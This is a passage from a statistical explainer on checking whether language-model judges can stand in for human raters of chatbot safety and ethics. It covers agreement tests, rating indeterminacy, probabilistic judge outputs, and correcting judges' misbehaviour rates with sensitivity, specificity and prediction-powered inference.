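The vote counts in the constructed panel are enough to calculate the average advantage probabilities, but the winning rate depends on who cast each vote. In the extreme case described earlier, where the raters differ only in strictness, the judge has a higher alignment score than the most lenient rater on five replies and a lower score on one. Compared with the rater who objects to the first seven replies, it scores higher on none and lower on two. Overall, it is ahead of seven raters, level with two and behind three raters of middling strictness, but twelve replies are far too few for leads of this size to count as wins.

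### The best possible judge still follows the majority

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the labels are categories, the best judge their test allows always predicts the majority vote and has an advantage probability of 100% over every rater. This holds in the constructed panel because a rater who voted with the majority gets the same alignment score as the judge, and a dissenter gets a lower one. On the tied reply, the judge can choose either label, because removing a rater who chose the other one leaves six who agree with the judge and five who agree with that rater.

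So the human baseline changes how closely the judge must match the majority vote, which is still the target. If a panel split seven to five on every reply, a judge that always matched the majority would score perfectly on this test, even if the same five people were in the minority each time.

Calderon and colleagues' results support this reading. On tasks with category labels, they ranked six language models by average advantage probability and by accuracy against the majority, and the two rankings were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.92. A developer choosing between two judges will therefore usually pick the same one with either measure. The human baseline is more useful for deciding whether either judge is good enough.

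The researchers tested models that are now out of date, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but one result directly concerns chatbot replies. Four experts had assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. GPT-4o beat three of the four experts on the combined labels. When the researchers tested the ten qualities separately, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four other qualities, which often called for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

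### Replacing one label in a panel of three

Testing raters one at a time works only if each of them labelled many of the same replies. In large collections, a rater may label only a few items. Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the earlier test, designed AltRA-Test for such data. It uses only the set of labels on each reply, not the raters' identities.

The researchers drew a random sample of replies, with repeats allowed, and picked three human labels for each. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, then replaced one of the three labels on every reply with the judge's and calculated alpha again. If the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, alpha should hardly change. They repeated this 300 times for each judge and dataset, drawing new replies and labels each time, to see how much the change in alpha varied by chance.

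For the constructed panel, the average result can be worked out from the vote counts. A mixed panel of three has two human raters and the judge. The two humans agree with each other 63.9% of the time, and each agrees with the judge 72.2% of the time on average. Including the judge therefore raises the panel's raw agreement from 63.9% to 69.4%, and its chance-corrected agreement from 0.27 to 0.38, leaving out alpha's adjustment for small samples.

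A judge can also pass if it lowers alpha slightly. The margin adapts to how much the raters disagree, and for panels of three the default is:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

If the raters' alpha is 0.9, the judge may lower it by at most 0.01. If it is 0.28, as in the constructed panel, the judge may lower it by at most 0.072. The judge passes if the drop in alpha stays within this margin in about 95% of the repeated draws.

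Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated raters and judges, where they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the judges that made fewer errors than the raters and only about 1% of those that made more. The results were similar on a collection of photographs with known contents, where the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

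This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer. In another simulation, which is closer to a dispute over values, they divided the raters into a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct labels. Judges that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when they were slightly more careless than the raters. When the larger group dominated the panel, judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even when they were more careful than the raters.

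### Current judges on safety and moral judgement

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, so there were 201 pairs of judge and dataset. With the default prompt, which told the model to reason before answering, judges passed in 71 pairs (35%). When each judge used its best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%).

The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because trying up to five prompts gives a judge up to five chances to pass, and some passes may be luck. The best single method, a majority vote across three prompts, passed in 83 pairs. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 but none of Anthropic's Claude models, so the results don't cover every judge that developers now use.

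Two of the datasets are especially relevant to safety and ethics. DICES contains the safety ratings of chatbot conversations described earlier, which Omar and colleagues treated as a three-point scale. Scruples contains people's moral verdicts on real-life anecdotes, so its raters judged human conduct rather than chatbot replies. The table shows alpha after the judge replaced one person in each panel of three using the default prompt, but the verdicts on DICES are for each judge's best prompt.

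| Judge | Alpha on DICES (all-human: 0.20) | Passes on DICES with best prompt | Alpha on Scruples (all-human: 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | yes | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.06 | no | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.10 | no | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.16 | yes | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.16 | yes | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | yes | 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.12 | no | 0.14 |
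| Qwen3-14B | 0.16 | no | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | no | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | no | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | no | 0.08 |

With the default prompt, ten of the eleven judges lowered agreement on DICES. With their best prompt, four judges passed. Three of these left alpha at or slightly below the human figure, and the fourth, Gemma-3-12B, a small model that anyone can download, raised it.

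The Scruples results look very different. All three Gemini models raised agreement well above the human level. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost certainly passed, because it failed on only four datasets, and Omar and colleagues name four datasets other than Scruples on which no judge passed. The averages for the two GPT-5.6 models were within the margin of about 0.06 from the human figure, but that doesn't guarantee a pass. The six smaller models at the bottom of the table all lowered agreement by much more than the margin, and no other prompt brought any of them within it.

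Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the best judges of moral anecdotes and the worst judge of chatbot safety, while Gemma-3-12B did better than people on safety and worse than them on moral verdicts. A developer can't assume that a judge that passes on one kind of ethical question will pass on another. Scruples has also been public since 2021, so some models may have seen its anecdotes or verdicts during training. Calderon and colleagues raise the same worry about datasets in their own study.

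The result also depends on which humans the judge is compared with. Omar and colleagues repeated the DICES test within 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. The failures were narrow, and a judge tested 13 times is more likely to fail at least once by chance, so the results don't prove that the judges treat any group's views badly. But they show that "as good as a human rater" can mean as good as an average rater from a mixed crowd, which may not be the standard a developer needs.

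### Why a judge can do well with the average rater and still lower agreement

GPT-4's labels correlated more strongly than the median rater's with the share of DICES raters who called a reply unsafe, yet newer judges lower agreement, measured by alpha, on the same conversations. The studies used different models, scales and raters, which may explain some of the contrast. But a single judge can also produce both results, because a difference in strictness can lower alpha without affecting correlation.

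Suppose a large panel rates ten replies. Each of the first five draws objections from 70% of the raters, and each of the other five from 30%. A judge objects to two of the first five and none of the rest. Its labels correlate with the share of objectors at 0.5, and a typical rater's correlate at 0.4, so by this measure the judge is better than most people.

The judge agrees with a random rater 58% of the time, as often as two raters agree with each other. But the judge is much more lenient, objecting to a fifth of the replies, while the raters object half the time. When the judge replaces one person in a panel of three, the overall rate of objections falls from 50% to 40%. Two labels drawn at random are then more likely to match, so chance agreement rises from 50% to 52%. Observed agreement stays at 58%, so chance-corrected agreement falls from 0.16 to about 0.13.

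Strictness may also explain why results on DICES differed so much between tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat 81% of the raters on the alternative annotator test, which doesn't correct for chance, but failed AltRA-Test. Nine of the eleven judges passed the alternative annotator test, and four passed AltRA-Test. The agreement figures alone don't show how much of this gap comes from leniency or strictness and how much from judges and raters objecting to different replies. A developer can find out by checking how often the judge uses each label. If the judge's only fault is leniency, changing its prompt or threshold may fix the problem.

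Omar and colleagues also ran the Statistical Turing Test, an earlier method that checks whether a judge's effect on agreement can be distinguished from a person's. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna passed it on DICES. A judge can fail by making the panel too consistent. Gemma-3-12B seems to have failed for this reason, since it passed a version that penalised only a loss of agreement. Greater consistency would suit a developer who wants reliable labels, but not a researcher who wants a simulated rater with a person's variability.

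### Two human checks and what they can support

The 2026 benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* uses Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge to measure whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or encourage dependence. The paper cites a check against six annotators, who labelled 30 replies each, as confirmation that the judge is reliable. The judge's kappa of 0.71 would be strong if two annotators typically reached 0.6 with each other, and weak if they reached 0.9. Without a figure for agreement between annotators, the check shows that the judge agrees with people well above chance, but not that it could replace one of them.

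The judge and the annotators disagreed on 13.3% of labels. That matters for the benchmark's headline figures because Grok 4.7, the best of the 26 chatbots tested, broke the rules in only 13.8% of checks. If most of the judge's disagreements with people were in the same direction, the true rate could be quite different. The ranking of chatbots is more secure because it hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was used as the judge instead, although all three judges could share a bias.

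*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a human baseline. The study examined whether models write harmful material in their reasoning before giving a safe-looking answer. Two language models scored each text from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, and the researchers averaged their scores. Three people scored 80 samples the same way, giving 1,600 scores each. Li and colleagues report that the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another on exact scores, safe-or-unsafe labels and correlation.

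This is the right comparison, but the first two measures can be very easy to pass. Most texts in the study received low scores, since a question about poison has little to do with copyright or election interference. Suppose each rater independently gives a score above 1 only 5% of the time. Two raters will then agree about 90% of the time. A judge that always answers 1 will never detect a violation, but it will agree with each rater 95% of the time.

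The correlation is better evidence, because a judge that always answers 1 doesn't correlate with any rater. But correlation across all twenty principles could come largely from recognising which principles a text touches on, rather than from judging how serious the violation is. The 1,600 scores also come from only 80 samples, so they carry less information than scores from 1,600 separate texts would. Averaging two judges' scores cancels out some of their errors, an advantage a single human rater doesn't have.

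It is therefore reasonable to infer that, for broad safety labels, the judges are about as consistent with people as another person would be. That consistency offers less support for one of the study's main findings, that reasoning is on average slightly more harmful than the final answer. The largest average difference for any model was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. The judges could produce a gap of that size by scoring reasoning slightly more harshly, and their general agreement with people wouldn't reveal this bias.

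### When the raters barely agree

Critics of the human baseline can object that a judge can easily outperform raters who are bad at the task. A developer could recruit careless raters, show that the judge agrees with them better than they agree with one another, and claim human-level performance. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their test this way. They ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed and, where agreement was low, to use a margin below 0.1 and collect more labels.

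AltRA-Test has a similar problem, because its margin grows as the raters' agreement falls. Suppose 30% of raters object to each reply, so their labels carry no information about which replies are worse and their alpha is 0. A judge that accepts every reply regardless of its content would lower alpha to about −0.06. That drop is within the margin of 0.1, so the judge would pass with enough replies.

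Omar and colleagues measured how often this happens by simulating a judge that labels at random. When the raters' alpha was below 0.05, the random judge passed in 62% to 92% of runs. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and never when alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. These results support their rule of using the test only when the raters' alpha is at least 0.2.

This is a good answer to the objection that any judge can beat raters who disagree with each other. It leaves some margin above the level at which random judges started to pass, and it would rule out the worst panels. But it can't detect mistakes that the raters and the judge share. DICES also barely qualifies, with an alpha of 0.20 overall and between 0.14 and 0.25 within the 13 groups.

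Alpha describes the whole sample, which is a greater difficulty for ambiguous replies. The constructed panel's alpha of 0.28 depends on the replies that most raters saw the same way. On replies 6, 7 and 8, where the votes were seven to five or tied, alpha is about −0.04. A developer who tested the judge only on replies like these would have to abandon the test under the 0.2 rule, however competent the raters were.

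The judge's lead over the raters disappears on the same three replies:

| Replies | Judge agrees with a random rater | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| The nine clearer replies | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| Replies 6, 7 and 8 | 44.4% | 46.5% |

On the nine clearer replies, the judge does much better than individual raters because it always sides with the majority, while they sometimes dissent. On the three contested replies, it is no better than a randomly chosen rater and perhaps slightly worse. Based on these results, a developer could fairly let the judge replace a rater on everyday replies while still sending contested ones to people.

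## The view that the raters' disagreement is part of the answer

A developer who wants to send contested replies to people can't identify them from a majority label. In the constructed panel, all twelve raters objected to reply 1 and only seven objected to reply 6, yet both replies are labeled "unacceptable". Accepting either reply counts as one miss for a judge, although five raters also accepted reply 6 and none accepted reply 1.

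Some researchers therefore want to keep the votes instead of reducing them to a label. The developer would record that 100% of raters objected to reply 1 and 58% to reply 6, then check how close the judge comes to those shares. The developer might use a filter to block a reply that everyone finds unacceptable, but respond to a seven-to-five split by rewriting the criterion or having the chatbot answer more cautiously. Shares also distinguish chatbots that look equally bad by majority label, such as one whose bad replies offend every rater and one whose bad replies offend slightly more than half.

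### Whether the instructions invite disagreement

This view is older than language-model judges. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that not every item has one correct label and that disagreement between raters carries information about the item. Plank (2022) argued similarly in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* and urged researchers to account for the variation when they collect data, train models and evaluate them.

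Whether a split vote is information or a fault depends partly on the raters' instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes descriptive instructions, which invite raters to give their own views, from prescriptive instructions, which tell them to apply one view whether or not they share it.

For the daughter who wants to disable her father's car, a descriptive instruction might be "Would you find this reply acceptable?" A seven-to-five split is then a finding about people's opinions, which a developer loses by recording only "unacceptable". A prescriptive instruction might tell raters to treat deceiving a competent adult as mistreatment unless it averts a serious danger, even if they dislike that rule. A split would then suggest that some raters misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

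The case for keeping the shares is therefore strongest when the instructions are descriptive. A weaker case remains when they are prescriptive, because few rules settle every reply, and a careful rater could think the rule supports either label.

### Two panels with the same views and different votes

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this **rating indeterminacy**, meaning that the criteria have several valid interpretations and a rater may find more than one label reasonable. A workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, attributes it to instructions that leave out context, such as how bad the father's near-misses were, or that rely on a poorly defined concept, such as mistreatment.

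Most checks use **forced choice**, where each rater must pick one label. The alternative is to let raters mark every label they find reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call the labels a rater marks a **response set**. With two labels, a rater can mark "unacceptable", "acceptable" or both.

Two panels can hold the same views of a reply and still give it different majority labels. In an invented example, five of twelve raters think that only "unacceptable" is reasonable, three think that only "acceptable" is, and four could defend either label. When they have to choose, those four pick "acceptable", so the reply passes by seven votes to five. A second panel is split in the same way, but its four undecided raters pick "unacceptable" when in doubt, so it rejects the reply by nine votes to three.

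Suppose the developer runs two judges on the reply twelve times each, once with each type of instruction. Judge A has the same mix of views as the panels and flags doubtful replies. Judge B never finds both labels reasonable.

| | Only "unacceptable" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Only "acceptable" is reasonable | Forced choice of "unacceptable" | Marks "unacceptable" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
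| Panel that passes doubtful replies | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Panel that flags doubtful replies | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Judge A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Judge B | 5 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

A developer who has only the forced choices of the panel that passes doubtful replies will prefer Judge B, which matches them perfectly. But Judge B's response sets differ from the panel's. If the developer's policy is to withhold any reply that at least half of the raters could reasonably call unacceptable, this reply would be withheld based on the panel's response sets or Judge A's, but sent based on Judge B's.

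The forced votes can't reveal the problem, because they mix two things together:

share choosing "unacceptable" = share who find only that label reasonable + *f* × share who find either reasonable

Here *f* is the fraction of undecided raters who pick "unacceptable" when forced to choose. It is 0 for the panel that passes doubtful replies, giving a total of 5/12, and 1 for the panel that flags them, giving 9/12. The developer observes only the total, so many combinations of views and habits fit it equally well.

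The study's preprint, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), states that infinitely many distributions of response sets can fit the same forced choices. It also proves that forced-choice and response-set ratings will always rank judges in the same order only under a strong condition, which the researchers say rarely holds.

### Ways of summarising the raters and scoring the judge

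Guerdan and colleagues set out several ways to summarise the raters' answers, each of which goes with different measures of agreement. Applied to the panel that passes doubtful replies, they give very different pictures:

| Summary of the raters' answers | Result for this reply | Measures that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Most common forced choice | acceptable | raw agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
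| Share of forced choices for each label | 42% unacceptable, 58% acceptable | KL divergence, cross-entropy |
| Labels that at least half the raters find reasonable | both | coverage, meaning whether the judge's label is one of them |
| Share of raters who find each label reasonable | 75% unacceptable, 58% acceptable | mean squared error |

The percentages in the bottom row add up to more than 100% because some raters marked both labels.

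KL divergence measures how badly the judge's shares predict the raters' choices. For each label, the developer calculates

raters' share × log(raters' share / judge's share)

and adds up the results. The total is 0 when the shares are identical. It becomes very large when the judge gives almost no probability to a label that many raters chose, so this measure punishes overconfidence. Starting from the judge's shares instead, by swapping the two throughout the formula, gives a different number.

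The study's preferred measure, mean squared error on the response sets, is simpler. For each label, the developer subtracts the share of raters who find it reasonable from the judge's share and squares the difference, then adds the squares for each reply and averages these totals over the replies. In the example, Judge A scores a perfect 0, and Judge B scores (0.42 − 0.75)² + (0.58 − 0.58)², or 0.11. The forced choices had ranked Judge B above Judge A.

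### What happened when the researchers ranked real judges

The published study covers 11 rating tasks and uses nine commercial language models as judges. The preprint describes eight of them, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B. The judges rated, among other things, whether summaries were fluent, whether text was factually consistent and whether it was toxic. The researchers ran each judge ten times per item to estimate how often it chose each label.

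They then asked how well each measure of agreement would help a developer pick a judge for two tasks. The first was content filtering, where a good judge makes the same decisions as the raters about what to suppress. The second was estimating how common a property is, such as the percentage of a chatbot's replies that are toxic.

Judges picked by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those picked by response sets. According to the preprint, reversals in the rankings are common and sometimes severe. A judge ranked best under the standard method can be among the worst under a method that allows several reasonable labels.

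When Guerdan and colleagues compared judges on the fluency of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but the version of KL divergence that starts from the judge's shares ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in the estimate by 28 percentage points. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, however, Cohen's kappa ranked the least biased judge first.

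These results have one major limitation, which is that the researchers had no response sets from people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have marked a second label. They expressed this as a single number, β. In the terms used here, β is the chance that a rater who chose "acceptable" would also have found "unacceptable" reasonable. The developer can then work out:

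share who find "unacceptable" reasonable = share who chose it + β × share who chose "acceptable"

For the panel that passes doubtful replies, four of the seven raters who chose "acceptable" could have defended the other label, so β is 4/7. The formula then gives 5/12 + 4/7 × 7/12, which is the correct 9/12. The researchers tried a range of values of β for people, taken from the judges' values, which ran from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency task alone.

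The study gives strong evidence that judges differ in how they settle doubtful cases, because the researchers observed this directly. It also shows that the standard method can pick a bad judge if people settle such cases differently from judges, but it doesn't show how often people do. The judge models are old, so their ranking isn't a reliable guide to current models.

The advice is easier to rely on than the exact percentages, since following it takes little effort. Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do when they can't choose between answers, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it. Where that isn't possible, they suggest collecting response sets. A developer who already has a large set of forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small part of it, then use them to estimate β for the rest. In their experiments,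 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete knowledge. If only forced choices are available, they found that the version of KL divergence that starts from the raters' shares often did best, though other measures did better once β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

The researchers concede that response sets may take raters more effort, but the extra work is small for a panel of twelve people and twelve replies. The developer would learn whether a seven-to-five split came from two groups who were sure of their votes or from twelve people who could have voted either way.

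### Getting a probability from a judge

Comparing a single "acceptable" with a 58% share isn't very informative, so the developer needs a number from the judge as well. The developer can get one by running the judge repeatedly with the same prompt. If the judge calls a reply unacceptable in four runs out of ten, its share is 40%. This works only if the developer lets the model choose its words with some randomness. Otherwise, the runs will be nearly identical and the share will be close to 0% or 100% on every reply.

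A judge's scores do vary between runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores for each response and found that at least a fifth of the scores differed from the judge's most frequent score. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that judges were inconsistent with themselves, and that in the worst case their ratings were almost arbitrary.

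This variation does not necessarily reflect human disagreement. A judge's verdict might vary between runs because a reply's wording is confusing, even though every rater finds the reply harmless, or it might stay the same across ten runs on a reply that splits the panel. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate. If a judge calls a reply unacceptable half the time in the long run, about a third of sets of ten runs will still have a share of unacceptable verdicts of 30% or less, or 70% or more.

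The developer can instead ask the judge for a percentage. If the developer wants to compare the answer with the raters' shares, the question should be "What percentage of raters would object?", and the prompt should describe the raters and their instructions. "How confident are you that this reply is unacceptable?" is a question about the judge's certainty in its own label, which is different from a prediction about people. For example, a judge could be almost certain that a reply will divide the panel evenly.

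Neither method guarantees a useful number. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that judges' scores were poorly calibrated and that ties were so common that the scores barely separated good responses from bad ones. With either method, the developer has to check the judge's percentages against the votes.

### A judge that always answers 50%

The obvious check, averaging the distance between the judge's number and the raters' share on each reply, gives an absurd result on the constructed panel.

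The judge's label counts as 100% when it objects to a reply and 0% when it accepts one. On reply 2, the judge and eleven of the twelve raters objected, so the distance is 1/12. On reply 6, the judge accepted the reply but seven raters objected, so the distance is 7/12. The distances for the twelve replies, in twelfths, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 6, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1. They add up to 40/12, an average of 0.278 per reply.

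A judge that answers 50% every time, without reading anything, does better. Its distances are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 twelfths, which average 0.25. Even a yes-or-no judge that matched every majority would do no better.

The useless constant judge scores better because its answer is never far from the raters' shares. A yes-or-no judge is far from the shares whenever the raters are split, even if its label is sensible. The constant judge's advantage is therefore greatest on ambiguous replies. On replies 6, 7 and 8, its average distance is 0.056, compared with 0.556 for the yes-or-no judge. A developer who tested only on ambiguous replies might conclude that the constant judge judged them almost perfectly.

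The developer can detect this with a second measure, which checks whether the judge gives higher numbers to the replies that more raters objected to. One option is Pearson's correlation, which Movva and colleagues used on DICES. A judge that gives every reply the same number shows no correlation. The original judge's labels have a correlation of 0.76 with the shares of raters who objected. The judge accepted one reply and rejected the other in 35 pairs, and in 33 of those pairs the rejected reply had drawn more objections.

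Correlation isn't enough by itself either, because it ignores strictness, as in the study of managers. A judge whose predicted percentage is always half the share of raters who object has a correlation of 1, but it predicts that only 50% will object to a reply that everyone found unacceptable.

Suppose the developer improves the original judge by running it ten times on each reply. For replies 1 to 12, it gives the label "unacceptable" in 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 4, 6, 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of the runs. Its most frequent label for each reply is the same as before, but the percentages now show which replies it labels inconsistently.

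| Judge | Average distance from the raters' shares (lower is better) | Correlation with the shares (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original yes-or-no labels | 0.278 | 0.76 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | none |
| Always half the raters' share | 0.271 | 1.00 |
| Majority label every time, accepting reply 7 | 0.250 | 0.87 |
| Original judge, share of ten runs | 0.119 | 0.96 |

Only the judge with ten runs does well on both measures. A developer who reports closeness to the shares should therefore also report a measure of whether the judge tells replies apart, and include the score of a constant answer for comparison. Small differences in either column mean little, because a share taken from twelve raters is a rough estimate.

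### Judges on questions without a consensus

A judge could do badly on both measures if it takes a firm side where people are divided. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested for this tendency in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They took questions with two defensible answers from ten datasets, on topics including moral dilemmas, social customs, personal tastes, political controversies and unsolved scientific questions. Where they had human votes, they generally kept only questions on which no answer got more than 70% of the votes.

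They gave the questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in three setups. When a model answered a question itself, it could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. When it acted as a judge, it read a short case for each side, written by another copy of the same model. It then either compared the two cases, with a tie allowed, or scored each one from 0 to 10. In the third setup, two copies of a model debated the question and another copy decided the outcome.

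The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side as judges or in debates, so a chatbot that gives balanced answers may not be a balanced judge. Radharapu and colleagues also found that models rarely stayed neutral unless the prompt offered neutrality as an option, which supports the advice to give judges a "maybe" label.

A judge may prefer one of two essays because of how well it is written, so the result doesn't prove that the judges had opinions on the questions themselves. The researchers found that the judges were sensitive to the quality of reasoning and presentation, and that the judges became extremely neutral when one-word answers replaced the essays. Both findings suggest that much of the apparent side-taking was a response to the essays.

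The setting also differs from a safety check. In the experiment, the models chose between two essays on whether to deceive one's parents, while a judge checking the reply about the father's car applies a written criterion to that one reply. The models also date from 2024. But the experiment gives a developer a good reason to test how a judge behaves on questions that divide people, in the role it will have.

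### A filter still has to decide

Defenders of majority voting start from the practical objection that a filter must either send a reply or withhold it, even when raters split 58% to 42%. On this argument, keeping the vote shares only delays the decision.

A majority label treats a reply as unacceptable when more than half the raters object, and that threshold may be wrong for some products. The developer of a chatbot that talks to people in crisis might want to withhold any reply that a third of raters find dangerous, while the developer of a tool for novelists might want to withhold a reply only if two thirds object. If the labels record the share of raters who object, the developer can choose the threshold later, explain the choice openly and change it without collecting new labels.

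On the constructed panel, the threshold affects both which replies the filter should withhold and how good the ten-run judge seems. Each threshold applies to both the raters' shares and the judge's percentages.

| Withhold if the share is at least | By the raters' shares | By the judge's percentages | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | replies 1 to 9 | replies 1 to 8 | 11 of 12 |
| One half | replies 1 to 7 | replies 1 to 5, 7 and 8 | 10 of 12 |
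| Two thirds | replies 1 to 5 | replies 1 to 5 | 12 of 12 |

The yes-or-no version of this judge withholds the same seven replies whatever the threshold, and decides correctly on ten of the twelve each time. A developer with only its labels couldn't make the filter stricter or more lenient without rewriting the prompt.

A flexible threshold can also be abused. Someone who wanted to make this judge look good could pick two thirds after seeing the results and report perfect agreement. The developer should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the judge's answers, though after seeing the raters' votes if necessary. The choice should depend on how much worse it is to send a harmful reply than to withhold a harmless one, which can't be determined from the raters' votes or the judge's answers.

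Another difficulty is that a share counts careless votes as well as considered ones. The lone objection to reply 12 makes the share 8% whether or not it was a slip. A majority vote would cancel out a slip, but a judge can match the share only by predicting it. Guerdan and colleagues include such errors in their full model, but assume in their main comparisons that there are none. A developer with a small panel can ask the raters to label some replies again a week later, without showing them their earlier answers, and ask about any label that has changed. This will show how many of the dissenting votes the raters still agree with, though it won't identify every mistake.

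## The view that human labels should be used to correct the judge

Many developers run a judge over thousands of replies to estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves, then compare the rate with last month's or with another chatbot's. They don't need the judge to settle individual replies. Even if it is wrong about many of them, the rate will be right if its misses and false alarms cancel out. A judge that makes fewer errors can still give a badly wrong rate if they are all misses or all false alarms.

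Agreement scores don't show the direction of a judge's errors, so on this view the developer should use human labels to measure misses and false alarms separately, then correct the judge's rate.

### A lenient judge and a strict judge

Suppose most raters would object to 20 of a chatbot's 100 replies, and the developer will release it only if the rate of such replies is 15% or lower. A lenient judge flags ten of those 20 replies and no others. A strict judge flags all 20, plus ten that most raters would accept.

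| Judge | Raw agreement with the majority | Cohen's kappa | Replies flagged | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.62 | 10% | release |
| Strict | 90% | 0.74 | 30% | hold back |

Both judges have 90% agreement and a kappa that counts as "substantial", but they lead to opposite decisions. The strict judge happens to be right this time, but it would also have held back a chatbot with a true rate of 10%, because it would have flagged about 21% of that chatbot's replies.

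Two measures from medical testing distinguish these judges. **Sensitivity** is the share of unacceptable replies the judge flags, and **specificity** is the share of acceptable replies it does not flag. The lenient judge has 50% sensitivity and 100% specificity, while the strict judge has 100% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity.

### Working back to the true rate

The replies a judge flags are a mixture of bad replies that it caught and good replies that it flagged by mistake:

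flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lenient judge, this is (0.10 + 1 − 1) / (0.5 + 1 − 1), or 20%. For the strict judge, it is (0.30 + 0.875 − 1) / (1 + 0.875 − 1), which is also 20%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

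In the constructed panel, the judge flagged five of the six replies that the majority found unacceptable, a sensitivity of 83%. It accepted four of the five that the majority found acceptable, a specificity of 80%. If the same judge flags 40% of a large set of new replies, the corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.80 − 1), or about 32%.

The correction matters even more when misbehaviour is rare. If only 2% of the new replies were unacceptable, this judge would flag about 21%, nearly all of them false alarms. If the developer then halved the true rate to 1%, the flagged rate would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues show that imperfect judges generally overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this judge, the crossover is at a true rate of about 55%.

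### How uncertain the correction is

The 32% figure was calculated as if sensitivity and specificity were known, but the developer estimated sensitivity from six replies and specificity from five. Exact 95% intervals, calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count, run from 36% to 99.6% for sensitivity and from 28% to 99.5% for specificity.

These intervals barely constrain the corrected rate. A judge that catches only 40% of bad replies and never flags a good one would flag 40% of the new replies if all of them were bad. A judge that catches every bad reply but wrongly flags 40% of good ones would also flag 40% if none of them were bad. Both cases are roughly within the intervals. Lee and colleagues' approximate interval for the corrected rate, which combines the uncertainty in both measures, runs from 0% to 69%, even if the judge has labelled an unlimited number of new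 replies.

A useful correction needs far more labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of all answers correct. A developer using this judge would need about 200 human-labelled answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. When the researchers corrected a judge's estimates of how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, the intervals averaged between 18 and 27 points wide.

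With that many human labels, a developer could also ignore the judge and count how many replies people rejected. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than this count, assuming plenty of labels and unlimited use of the judge. If half of all replies are bad, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. If only 5% are bad, both must be above about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6, met this condition. The older GPT-4.1-mini met it on a different benchmark, so whether the corrected estimate is more precise depends on the task as well as the judge.

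### Prediction-powered inference

**Prediction-powered inference** (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. In its simplest form:

estimated rate = judge's average on the new replies + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled replies

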